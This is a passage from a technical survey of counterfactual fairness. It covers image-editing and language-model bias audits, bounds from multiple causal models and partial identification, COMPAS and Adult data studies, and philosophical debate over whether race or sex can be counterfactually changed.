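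A second group of annotators found that about 97% and 99% of the remaining edits had changed sex correctly. Blond hair, gray hair and smiling, the only other features checked, were unchanged in 96% and 94% of cases. The first annotators were instructed not to reject an image just because its makeup had changed, so a classifier that reacts to makeup could still appear to react to sex.

A change in makeup is an error if the auditor wants to isolate the effect of a jawline or a beard. But being a man instead of a woman would probably have affected whether the person wore makeup, so a counterfactual about the person should perhaps include the change. The same is true of hair length, which Jung and colleagues treat as correlated with visible sex characteristics but not caused by them. They found that one training method reduced the share of labels that changed after an edit from 10.3% to 2.5%,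 but the largest gap in prediction rates between men and women with the same true label grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. Their explanation is that a classifier can rely on hair length and still pass the edit test, because the edits are meant to preserve hair length.

Editing other attributes can also unintentionally change protected ones. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) shows that when a standard diffusion method edited the medical finding in a chest X-ray, it also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. Controlling the strength of the edit separately for different attributes suppressed these shifts and changed the finding about as well or better.

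*CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) replaces human reviewers with automatic checks. It edits features such as hairstyle and facial hair, not sex or race, and rejects edits that look unnatural, fail to make the requested change or alter an unrelated feature. In a survey of 1,583 accepted pairs, 96.9% preserved the person's identity, but only 84% met all the requirements.

Photographs that a model generates from scratch pose a similar problem. Yu and colleagues found that adding a generated portrait to a résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, but they warn that the portraits may also differ in hairstyle or glasses.

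None of these filters adds the effects that changing someone's group would have had. *Gender Slopes* (2020) deliberately holds smiling and age fixed while it changes gender or race. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) instead runs each change through a causal model of the attributes before generating the new image, so making someone older could also turn their hair gray. This is closer to the original definition, but the result again depends on the causal model.

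### Random variation between outputs

Generative models may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so when two prompts that differ only in identity get different responses, the change of identity may not be the cause. Suppose a screening model accepts a particular CV with probability 0.9, whatever name is on it. The model is counterfactually fair, because the definition compares probabilities. But if an auditor submits the CV once under each of two names, the decisions will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

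Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that randomness in the model's output breaks the consistency that counterfactual tests rely on. They recommend using paired prompts and controlling the random seeds and the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each word. Otherwise, the auditor can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the prompt.

They demonstrated the problem on a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often the answers contained stereotyped keywords and used the rate for the worst-affected group. That rate was 23% for prompts to continue a story and 4% for prompts to write a memo from a human resources department. An auditor who flags anything above 5% would therefore fail the model on the story prompts and pass it on the memo prompts. With the prompts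 fixed, the rate varied between 9.4% and 12.5% depending on the random seed.

A fixed seed makes an audit repeatable, but one changed word can still alter every later word in a generated text. Toker and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the most probable next word, and their second CV still gained experience of leading teams. They mention averaging over several generated counterfactuals as an alternative. An auditor can also submit the unchanged CV to the system under test many times and compare how often the system's answers differ with how often they differ after a swap.

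## Can one verdict be replaced by a range or by agreement among models?

A school that doesn't know which causal model is right can look for a predictor that is roughly fair under every model it finds plausible. Or it can report the lowest and highest effects of A that are consistent with its data, which statisticians call partial identification.

### Fairness under several models at once

Suppose again that average test scores differ by 1.5 points between the groups, and that an unrecorded factor such as parents' education accounts for part of the gap. One expert believes A causes 1 point of it and recommends the predictor X − A. Another believes A causes 0.5 points and recommends X − 0.5A. Each predictor is fair under its expert's model and unfair under the other's.

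Averaging the two predictions gives X − 0.75A. If an applicant moved from group 0 to group 1, this average would rise by 0.25 under one model and fall by 0.25 under the other, so it is fair under neither. Russell, Kusner and colleagues advise against averaging for this reason in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). They add that regulations may require a practitioner to show that the worst case is limited.

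They instead allow the prediction to change a little under each model. Write f for the predictor and x′ for the features that a given model computes for a person when A changes from a to a′. The predictor satisfies (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness under that model if

$$|f(x, a) - f(x', a')| \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, given the person's record. If the record determines U, the condition either holds or fails, and δ plays no part. The tolerance is necessary because each additional model adds constraints, and in the limit only constant predictors are exactly fair under all of them, as happened with the unknown correlation ρ.

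In the example, the best compromise is w(X − 0.75A), where w is a weight. Its prediction changes by 0.25w under either model, so with ε = 0.1 the weight can be at most 0.4. The predictor therefore keeps at most 40% of the differences between applicants in the same group. If the experts disagreed more, the school could make less use of the test. With estimates of 0 and 1.5 points for the effect of A, for example, w could be at most about 0.13.

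To train such a predictor, Russell and colleagues add a penalty to the usual measure of error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\text{loss}_i + \lambda \sum_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max\{0,\ |f(x_i, a_i) - f(x'_{ij}, a'_i)| - \varepsilon\}$$

Here i indexes people, j indexes models, and x′ᵢⱼ is person i's counterfactual record under model j. The penalty is zero when the change is within ε. They try a range of values for λ and keep the smallest one at which the condition holds for 95% of people under every model. The school needs counterfactuals only for training, so it never has to infer a new applicant's U.

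They tested the method on Black and white students in the law school data, using the Level 2 and Level 3 models from the 2017 paper as the two candidates. Lowering ε reliably reduced accuracy. They also used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Both candidate models for this task had hidden factors for juvenile and adult criminality but differed in some of their arrows. At small values of δ, logistic regression and a three-layer neural network were both clearly more accurate than a constant predictor, and approached the accuracy of unconstrained predictors as ε grew.

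Some of the settings were lenient. The largest δ was 0.5, which lets the prediction change by more than ε in up to half of the counterfactuals that fit a person's record. Under every setting, the condition could also fail altogether for one person in twenty.

### When the true process is not on the list

The school's compromise predictor with w = 0.4 stays within its tolerance if A causes 0.8 points, because 0.8 lies between the two experts' figures. If A causes the whole gap of 1.5 points, the prediction changes by 0.3, three times the tolerance. So a predictor that stays within tolerance under every listed model also does so when the true effect lies between the models' figures, at least when everything is linear, but it may exceed the tolerance when the true effect lies outside them.

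Someone also has to supply the list of candidate models. In the peer reviews that the conference NIPS (2017) published with the paper, one reviewer objected that every candidate must be fully specified, with its equations and the distribution of its background variables. The authors replied that candidates could come from experts or from causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from patterns of independence in data. The reviewer answered that these algorithms rarely settle on one graph and, even when they do, don't supply the equations. As the ρ example showed, a graph alone doesn't determine a counterfactual. Another reviewer wanted to see many more than two or three models.

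Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, merge the experts' graphs into one. Voting on each arrow doesn't always work. Suppose one expert thinks that jobs affect study time and study time affects grades, another that study time affects grades and grades affect jobs, and a third that grades affect jobs and jobs affect study time. Each of the three arrows gets two votes out of three, and together they form a loop. The paper cites a theorem showing that, for three or more variables, no voting rule can always avoid loops if it accepts any loop-free graphs, treats each arrow separately and without bias, and doesn't copy one expert. Its own rule doesn't treat arrows separately, but considers them in order of their distance from the prediction.

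Zennaro and Ivanovska's *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) takes a cautious approach. It removes every variable that any expert considers a descendant of A, even if the other experts disagree. By Lemma 1, a predictor built on the remaining variables is fair under every expert's model, whatever the equations. But the paper warns that the procedure is quite likely to leave an empty graph.

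### Repeating the audit over many graphs

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério and colleagues use an algorithm to list the candidate graphs. They resample the training data, usually 100 times, run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect every graph consistent with the results. They then fit equations to each graph, compute everyone's counterfactual record, and count how many of a classifier's decisions change. The analyst doesn't supply a graph but can rule out particular arrows.

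They first tried this on 1,000 simulated records with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows, for a logistic regression, the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| Restriction on the graphs | Average share | 95% interval across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
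| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

The data are the same in every row. An analyst who puts A first would conclude that the classifier is very unfair, and one who rules out the arrow from A to X₁ would conclude that it is almost perfectly fair. Both intervals are fairly narrow, so neither analyst could tell from the width whether the restriction behind the interval was right.

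On the COMPAS data, they trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. Requiring race, age and sex to come before all other variables left 352 causal graphs. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, the share who would have received the opposite prediction had they been African-American was 42% for a random forest, 29% for gradient boosting and 27% for logistic regression. The widest of the three intervals ran only from 24.5% to 29.1%.

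On the Adult income data, the audit found little sign of discrimination by sex, with high uncertainty, when the authors imposed no restrictions. With a similar ordering of the variables, it found strong evidence of unfairness to women. Disagreement about the graph had actually increased, but the fairness results had become more certain. (The published counts of graphs contain an error here, since ten resampled datasets can't produce 29 different classes of graph.)

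These intervals cover only uncertainty about the graph's arrows. Valério and colleagues assume no hidden variables, fit linear equations, and compute one counterfactual per person for each graph. Like the answers from *CAFE*, the intervals therefore do not show that a quantity such as ρ is unknown.

### Searching every model that fits the data

Partial identification covers the uncertainty that remains once the causal graph is known. Suppose a school interviews applicants, and 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 pass. Group membership, A, has no causes in common with the interview result. The school admits 80% of those who pass and 30% of those who fail, by lottery, regardless of group.

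The equation for the interview could be anything, and U could have any distribution. But an applicant can respond to a change of group in only four ways, so we can sort all applicants into four types. Let s be the share who would pass in either group.

| Type of applicant | Result in group 0 | Result in group 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | Pass | Pass | s |
| Passes only in group 0 | Pass | Fail | 0.4 − s |
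| Passes only in group 1 | Fail | Pass | 0.7 − s |
| Never passes | Fail | Fail | s − 0.1 |

The shares follow from the two pass rates and the fact that all four add up to 1. No share can be negative, so s lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Every value in that range, and no other, gives a causal model that fits the data perfectly.

In group 0, 60% of applicants failed, and a share 0.7 − s of the whole group failed but would have passed in group 1. An applicant who failed would therefore have had a chance of (0.7 − s)/0.6 of passing in group 1, which is between 0.5 and 1. Her chance of admission there would have been between 0.55 and 0.8, compared with 0.3 in group 0. An applicant from group 0 who passed would have had a chance of s/0.4 of passing in group 1, which is between 0.25 and 1. Her chance of admission there would have been between 0.425 and 0.8, compared with 0.8 in group 0.

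So the school is unfair to the applicants who failed, whichever of these models is true. It may or may not be unfair to those who passed.

### Bounds from a formula and from a linear program

*Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) gives a formula for such bounds, assuming a known graph and independent background variables. The formula is needed for profiles that include a feature A may have changed, such as the interview result, because Plečko and Bareinboim's theorem leaves those profiles undetermined. It replaces the feature's unknown counterfactual value with the values that give the highest and lowest predictions.

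For either kind of applicant, this gives a counterfactual chance of admission between 0.3 and 0.8. The range is correct but wider than necessary, because the formula does not use the information in the pass rates about the four types.

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses those rates. Its method lists every type, treats the shares as unknowns, and finds the smallest and largest effects possible when the shares reproduce the observed data, are nonnegative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, which computers solve reliably. Since the types cover every possible equation, no narrower range would be correct under the same assumptions. The method can also restrict the effect to certain causal paths and allow for hidden common causes.

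The range then leads to one of three verdicts. With a tolerance τ, the predictor is fair to people with a given profile if the whole range lies between −τ and τ. It is unfair if the whole range lies above τ or below −τ. Otherwise, the data don't determine whether it is fair. The table applies the rule to the school with τ = 0.1.

| Applicant from group 0 | Change by formula | Verdict | Change by linear program | Verdict |
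|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0 to 0.5 | Undecided | 0.25 to 0.5 | Unfair |
| Passed | −0.5 to 0 | Undecided | −0.375 to 0 | Undecided |

Wu and colleagues found a similar improvement in simulated data without hidden common causes. At τ = 0.1, the formula's ranges left all four profiles undecided. The linear program's ranges showed that the predictor was fair for one profile (−0.078 to −0.021) and unfair for another (0.128 to 0.285). On the Adult data, they bounded the effect of sex for eight profiles of age, education and marital status. By the same rule, the linear program's ranges showed unfairness for four profiles and fairness for one, and left three undecided, compared with four undecided under the formula.

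Allowing for a hidden common cause of all the variables made the ranges useless. For one profile, the true effect was 0.151 and the range ran from −0.455 to 0.545. All four ranges in this test were exactly 1 wide, which is the width produced by subtracting the known probability of a positive prediction (about 0.455 here) from a counterfactual probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. The paper reports that every range contained the true effect and treats this as validation, but these ranges had to contain it because they covered every possible value.

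An auditor who knows the predictor can narrow the range, because a hidden cause can affect a prediction only through the predictor's inputs. At the school, the chance of admission would stay between 0.3 and 0.8 even if a hidden cause affected both group and interview result.

Linear programs also grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable has four types if it has one yes-or-no cause, 256 if it has three, and more than four billion if it has five. Wu and colleagues point out that only some of the variables need to be split into types.

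### Bounds on a partly known graph

A causal discovery algorithm often shows that two variables are directly linked but not which causes the other. Some variables are then descendants of A in some of the graphs that remain possible but not in others. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds for each possible set of descendants. It then adjusts a trained predictor's outputs to be as accurate as possible while keeping the worst bound within a tolerance, normally 0.05. Finding the possible descendants requires only the part of the graph around A, so there is no need to list all the graphs.

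The table compares the result with an ordinary predictor, one that uses only variables that are non-descendants of A in every remaining graph, and an "oracle" that uses all the non-descendants of A in the true graph. Unfairness is the difference between actual and counterfactual predictions.

| Predictor | Adult, accuracy | Adult, unfairness | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
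| Ordinary | 0.787 | 0.193 | 0.683 | 0.232 |
| Certain non-descendants | 0.704 | 0.097 | 0.631 | 0.188 |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.753 | 0.043 | 0.652 | 0.048 |
| Oracle | 0.685 | 0 | 0.614 | 0 |

On a third dataset, about public health insurance, the method reduced unfairness from 0.247 to 0.037, and accuracy fell from 0.784 to 0.748. In each case, it removed most of the measured unfairness and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

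However, nobody knows the true graph for these datasets. Su and colleagues drew one at random from the graphs that their discovery algorithm had not ruled out, so the "truth" was guaranteed to be among them. The results for the predictor that uses only certain non-descendants also look wrong. By Lemma 1, it should have no unfairness if the true graph is one of those remaining. It should also have no more information than the oracle, yet it is more accurate on all three datasets. Perhaps the competing methods used a different graph from the one that defined the truth. These problems make the comparison between methods less informative than it looks.

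The simulations are better evidence because their data came from known graphs. With 20 variables, the method reduced unfairness from 0.211 to 0.044 and accuracy from 0.857 to 0.835. Its performance also dropped less than its competitors' when arrows in the graph were deliberately removed or reversed. But the method assumes there are no hidden common causes, so these tests don't cover them.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

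In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim allow for hidden common causes and bound several kinds of effect, including the one in the definition of counterfactual fairness. They start from the difference between two groups in the probability of some outcome y, such as a high risk score. Call the groups a₀ and a₁, and let W stand for the variables through which A may affect the outcome. The difference splits into the same kinds of effect that Schröder and colleagues bounded:

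$$
\begin{aligned}
P(y \mid a_1) - P(y \mid a_0) ={}& \underbrace{P(y_{a_1} \mid a_1) - P(y_{a_0, W_{a_1}} \mid a_1)}_{\text{direct}} \\
&+ \underbrace{P(y_{a_0, W_{a_1}} \mid a_1) - P(y_{a_0} \mid a_1)}_{\text{indirect}} \\
&+ \underbrace{P(y_{a_0} \mid a_1) - P(y_{a_0} \mid a_0)}_{\text{spurious}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when A changes in the outcome's equation but W stays as it was. The indirect effect is the further change when W is then set to what it would have been under a₀. The spurious effect is the difference in outcome between the two groups when everyone's attribute is set to a₀.

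### Sampling models instead of searching them

Rho and colleagues draw a large sample of the models that fit the data and compute the effect in each. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run a causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and use background knowledge to discard implausible graphs.
2. For each remaining graph, give every hidden variable a limited number of values. Four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes need 2⁴ + 1 = 17. The paper proves that this is enough to reproduce any data and any effect of the kinds it studies.
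3. For each person in the data, draw a value of the hidden variables that could have produced the record.
4. Rebuild the equations at random so that they match the records and the drawn values.
5. Draw new probabilities for the hidden values, based on how often each occurred, and compute the effect.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 thousands of times, discard the early rounds, and report the middle 95% of the results.

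The test used 50,000 simulated records with four yes-or-no variables. The discovery algorithm and background knowledge led to a graph with hidden common causes that the true process didn't have, because the data didn't rule them out. The 95% intervals still contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. This is a success, but the test covered only three effects in one simulated process.

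### The COMPAS study

They then applied the method to the COMPAS score itself, counting scores above 5 on the ten-point scale as high. They split age at 30 and prior charges at two, and compared African-American defendants with everyone else. They kept 4,000 sampled models for each attribute. The table shows the 95% intervals, with the direct effect signed so that the three effects add up to the raw gap.

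| Attribute | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Over 30 | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.202 |
| Male | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.063 |

The inferred graph has no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero in every sampled model. Every model therefore gives the verdict that the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but this agreement follows from the graph, which was fixed before the sampling began.

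The spurious effect of race needed no search over models either. If race affects nobody's score, setting everyone's race to the same value changes no scores, so the spurious effect is the raw gap between the groups' rates of high scores. Those rates were about 49% for African-American defendants and 23.5% for the others. The interval of 0.235 to 0.277 reflects statistical error around that gap, not uncertainty about counterfactuals.

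The paper describes the interval as the rise in a person's chance of a high score had that person been African-American. But that rise is zero under the paper's own graph, because the spurious effect compares different people. Rho and colleagues also argue that a spurious effect can still be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output. For example, the algorithm might use or infer a defendant's zip code and so disadvantage African-American defendants. That concern is reasonable, but counterfactual fairness doesn't address it.

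For sex, the inferred graph has an indirect path but no direct one. The average effects could be positive or negative, but some results for particular records are more definite. The table shows how much a woman's chance of a high score would change if she were a man.

| Prior charges | Misdemeanor | Felony |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 0.079 to 0.474 | −0.063 to 0.310 |
| More than two | −0.356 to 0.066 | −0.408 to −0.020 |

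Two of the four intervals exclude zero; one lies above it and the other below. Exact counterfactual fairness requires zero for every record, so the score fails on these figures. With a tolerance of 0.1, all four cases would be undecided.

The change of direction may come partly from how prior charges were coded. In the counterfactual where she is a man, a woman with two or fewer prior charges could only stay in that category or move up, and a woman with more than two could only stay or move down. The same is true of the interview, where applicants who failed can only gain from a change of group and those who passed can only lose.

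Some of the intervals also come from models that fit the data imperfectly. In the data, about 31.5% of women had high scores, but in the sampled models the figure was mostly between 30% and 36%. For defendants under 30 with two or fewer prior charges, the sampling did not converge, so the paper gives no result.

### The graph still decides some verdicts

Valério and colleagues audited the COMPAS data for race, as did Rho and colleagues. One audit found that 27% to 42% of certain predictions would change with race, and the other found that none would. They audited different predictors and drew the groups differently, but they probably disagreed mainly because they explained the association between race and criminal record differently. Valério and colleagues put race first in the causal order and ruled out hidden causes, so any association had to be an effect of race. Rho and colleagues allowed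 hidden causes and attributed the association to them.

Neither interval revealed the disagreement. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery algorithm could have given a different graph. Their method accepts several graphs, but in the COMPAS study they used only one graph per attribute. If they had included a graph with an arrow from race to prior charges, the result of zero could have become a range.

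Even then, the range might not show it, because the method gives every graph equal weight. If 49 graphs imply no effect and one implies an effect of 0.3, only 2% of the sampled effects differ from zero. A 95% interval leaves out the top 2.5%, so it would run from 0 to 0.

### A 95% interval depends on a prior

The linear program finds the actual limits of what the data allow. Sampling gives some models more weight than others, according to a prior distribution over models. More data can't correct this prior, as with a Bayesian estimate of ρ.

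The data allow any s from 0.1 to 0.4, so if the applicant from group 0 who passed the interview had been in group 1, her chance of admission would have been lower by anything from 0 to 0.375. If the analyst considers every value of s equally likely, the 95% interval for this loss is only slightly narrower, from about 0.01 to 0.37. A prior that strongly favors an even spread over the four types (a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 21) shrinks the interval to about 0.12 to 0.22, even with unlimited data. At τ = 0.1, this change of prior alone changes the verdict from "undecided" to "unfair".

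Rho and colleagues state that their result holds for given priors. They suggest approximating the worst case with the minimum and maximum of the sampled effects. This range is safer than a 95% interval, though a few thousand samples may miss the extremes.

### When does a range settle the matter?

At the school, the range is enough to reach a verdict for applicants from group 0 who failed. Their chance of admission would have been at least 0.25 higher in group 1 for every s that fits the data, so no prior over those models can change the verdict. Assuming that nobody does worse in group 1 would fix s at 0.4 and the loss at exactly 0.25, but the school doesn't need that assumption to reach the verdict.

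The verdict depends on the assumption that A and the interview have no common cause. Without it, the change for these applicants could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the case is undecided again. An auditor can test a disputed arrow the same way, by recomputing the range for each graph that informed people still defend and checking whether the verdict changes.

A range can also establish that a predictor is nearly fair, as it did for one of the eight profiles in the Adult data. It can establish exact fairness only if it shrinks to zero, which happens when the predictor uses nothing that A affects. A school that wants to be sure of near fairness can change its predictor until the whole range fits within the tolerance. If it ignores group and sets τ at 0.1, its admission rates for those who pass and those who fail can differ by at most 10 percentage points, such as 60% and 50%.

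## Is there a true counterfactual for race or sex?

Bounds on a counterfactual are useful only if the counterfactual has a true value. We have assumed so far that the true process M\* determines what the applicant would have scored in the other group, and that the fitted model may get this score wrong. This is easy to accept when the groups are just labeled 0 and 1, but some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that there is a true value when the groups are races or sexes.

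### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against the idea that racial discrimination is the effect of changing a person's race and nothing else. (The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white makeup to see how New York would treat him as a white man.) An older objection to this idea is that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a police stop. Kohler-Hausmann sets this practical objection aside because an experiment that nobody can run may still be meaningful.

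Her own objection starts from constructivism, the view that racial categories are social rather than biological. Slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation created them over centuries, and present institutions maintain them. On this view, being Black in America means having a position in a system of social relations and meanings, whereas having freckles is just a property of the skin.

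Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an argument about causal graphs. Applied to the Berkeley admissions case, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A causal model assumes autonomy, which they call modularity: changing one equation leaves the others alone.
2. An arrow from sex to choice of department therefore treats the two as separate things, each of which would be what it is without the other.
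3. But sex, as a social category, partly consists of such patterns. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people regard math as a subject for men.
4. A thing does not cause what it consists of. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. If we remove one hydrogen atom, we have a hydroxide ion, not the same molecule with one feature altered.
5. So an intervention on those patterns changes what sex is, and we have no reason to expect the model's other equations to survive it.

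If the argument is sound, one cannot change a person's race or sex while holding everything else about them fixed, because some of their other traits are part of what it means to be of that race or sex.

The third step is the most open to question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend it with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. They argue that this is irrational and perhaps mean, but not wrong in the way that rejecting women is. It would be wrong in that way if society steered people with attached earlobes away from math and treated them as a type. They infer that the patterns causal graphs represent as effects of sex make sex a category worth protecting.

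The example explains why we protect sex and not earlobes, but it doesn't quite show that the patterns are parts of sex. Smoking deserves regulation because of the diseases it causes, yet those diseases are effects of smoking, not parts of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to tell a part from an effect. A family's history and neighborhood are plausibly parts of what race is in America, but a single applicant's test score hardly is.

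### Does the objection apply to one person's counterfactual?

Much of the argument concerns categories rather than individual people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine all Catholics giving up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, in which case "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. But they accept that a single Catholic can reject the Pope and skip Mass without changing what Catholicism is.

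Counterfactual fairness tests change one applicant's race or sex and leave society as it is. If one woman who applied to Berkeley had been a man, people would still have regarded math as a subject for men. The objection is therefore stronger against counterfactuals about whole populations, such as how Berkeley would have treated women if as many women as men had applied to study math. It is also stronger against the variants that separate a direct effect of sex from an indirect one, because these depend on distinguishing sex from what follows from it.

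Kohler-Hausmann makes a version of the objection that does apply to individuals. Race has shaped a person's medical care before birth, her neighborhood and her schooling, so it makes no sense to imagine exactly the same person with a different race. This seems right, and it counts against switching the entry for A and calling the result the same applicant. Kusner and colleagues' definition avoids part of the problem because it recalculates the schooling and the scores. Loftus and colleagues add that one can read the counterfactual as comparing two hypothetical people with the same U and different A, so nobody has to decide whether they are the same person.

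The modeler still has to decide what goes into U, and therefore which facts about an applicant are neither her race nor caused by it.

### What does the counterfactual presuppose about race?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider counterfactual fairness under three views of race. Skeptics hold that races don't exist, so a counterfactual has no race to change. Constructivists keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart think that race in this sense arguably can't be varied counterfactually outside that fight. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological attribute, as scientifically outdated.

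Kasirzadeh and Smart rule out the constructivist option too quickly. Checking a predictor for racial unfairness looks like part of the fight against injustice, so a constructivist could allow the counterfactual there. They also describe the criterion as changing a person's race while everything else about her stays the same, which is the shortcut rather than the original definition.

Their second argument is better. According to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true when Y happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X does. Similarity is vague, and people can rank the same worlds differently. Suppose a school rejects Nora, a Latina applicant. In the most similar worlds where she is not Latina, do her parents earn the same as they do now, or what other families in her new group earn? Structural equations give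 a definite answer, but only because somebody has already chosen the variables and the arrows between them.

Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want designers to record, before they use a counterfactual, what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, how they know which features do not depend on race, and what justifies keeping those features fixed.

### Narrower questions

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, such as sending a child to a different school or moving her family to a different neighborhood. Each of these may be possible, although nobody could carry out all of them together. This gives the counterfactual a meaning only once someone lists the narrower interventions, and two modelers with different lists would mean different things by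 the variable A.

A second reply replaces race with perceived race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying how decision-makers respond to the race they perceive. Researchers can vary that perception, for instance by changing the name on a job application. Kusner and colleagues accept such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe the perceived-race approach as predominant in causal inference, and point out that its results could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

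Perception also happens at a particular time, which researchers can use to decide what to hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit over 20,059 traffic stops in a North Carolina county. The judge faulted the government's expert for not controlling for factors such as the driver's attitude toward the police. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, controlling for attitude is a mistake if the officer had already perceived the driver's ethnicity, because the attitude may be a response to the officer's behavior.

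Kohler-Hausmann doubts that even these experiments isolate race. Suppose two résumés list the same high school diploma. American cities have segregated and neglected Black schools, so an employer may take the diploma to mean less on the Black applicant's résumé. If the researcher instead gives the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, the employer may draw other conclusions. Kohler-Hausmann still regards the experiments as good evidence of discrimination. In her view, we find them persuasive because we already believe that people with these credentials deserve the same response whatever their race.

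Neither side needs to dispute the results of experiments on perceived race, such as the name swaps in audits of language models. But these experiments can't measure how race affected the applicant's record. Greiner and Rubin accept this limit. Kohler-Hausmann quotes them as saying that much depends on a "willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, offer a third reply, which divides race into components. They propose two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures the response. The other measures the effect of a component that varies within a single racial group and that someone could change. In Kohler-Hausmann's account, the components include name, neighborhood and dialect. She objects that a component may have a different effect once the others have changed. For example, the relation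 between race and health might change if Black families had the incomes and neighborhoods of white families.

That is a serious problem for predictions about a transformed society, but for one applicant, a modeler can let the effect of each component depend on the others. It is harder to decide which components belong to race, and later work has not solved this problem. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) starts from the requirement that a person's race "and only their race" be different, which again depends on what counts as part of race. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause.

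### Should parental income change too?

Fawkes and colleagues left race out of their analysis of selection for a related reason. In America and many other Western countries, a child's race is correlated with her family's education, socioeconomic status and neighborhood, which affect almost everything measured later. Comparing the assignment of race to a randomized trial is therefore far-fetched from birth, before any selection takes place. Fawkes and colleagues also find it unclear whether a counterfactual should correct for such differences.

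When a counterfactual changes a person's race, a constructivist might want it to change the family's circumstances too, because the category is tied to historical differences in resources. It is then unclear how to interpret the counterfactual. Someone who thinks of race as a trait of the individual might keep the family's circumstances as they were.

To see how much depends on this, suppose that the law school also knows each applicant's parental income, F. On a standardized scale, F averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Test scores arise as

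X = 0.5A + 0.5F + U,

where U is independent of both A and F. Everybody accepts this equation, and no hidden causes are at work. The average scores of the two groups differ by 1 point, half of it through income.

Our applicant has A = 0, X = 1.2 and parental income F = 0.4, so her U is 1. If we change her race but keep her parents' income the same, her score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.7. If we also raise the income by 1, so that her family keeps its position relative to the group average, her score is 0.5 + 0.7 + 1 = 2.2. The table shows what four predictors would return.

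| Predictor | Actual record | Race changed, income kept | Race and income changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| X − 0.5A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| X − A | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| X − 0.5A − 0.5F | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The predictor X − 0.5A is fair if the counterfactual holds income fixed and unfair if income changes. The reverse is true for X − A. Demographic parity doesn't help us choose. X − A has the same average in both groups and X − 0.5A does not, but that only restates the 1-point difference in average scores.

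A child's race can't affect what her parents earned before she was born, which is a reason to hold their income fixed when only her race changes. If the parents' race is protected too, as Kusner and colleagues recommend, the counterfactual also changes the parents' race, and their income changes by the amount their race affected it. Suppose the parents' race accounts for half of the income gap and the grandparents' wealth for the other half. The applicant's parental income then rises by 0.5 and her score is 1.95, so neither X − 0.5A nor X − A is fair to her. Fawkes and colleagues point out that including the parents' race only moves the problem back a generation, since their race was itself correlated with the circumstances of their birth.

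More data would not settle whether "had she been of another race" includes a different parental income. A study of the parents' careers might show how far their race affected their earnings, and an experiment with cash grants might confirm the effect of income on test scores, but people could accept both findings and still disagree about which income to assume. The equation gives a score for every combination of race and income but doesn't determine which combination the school should enter.

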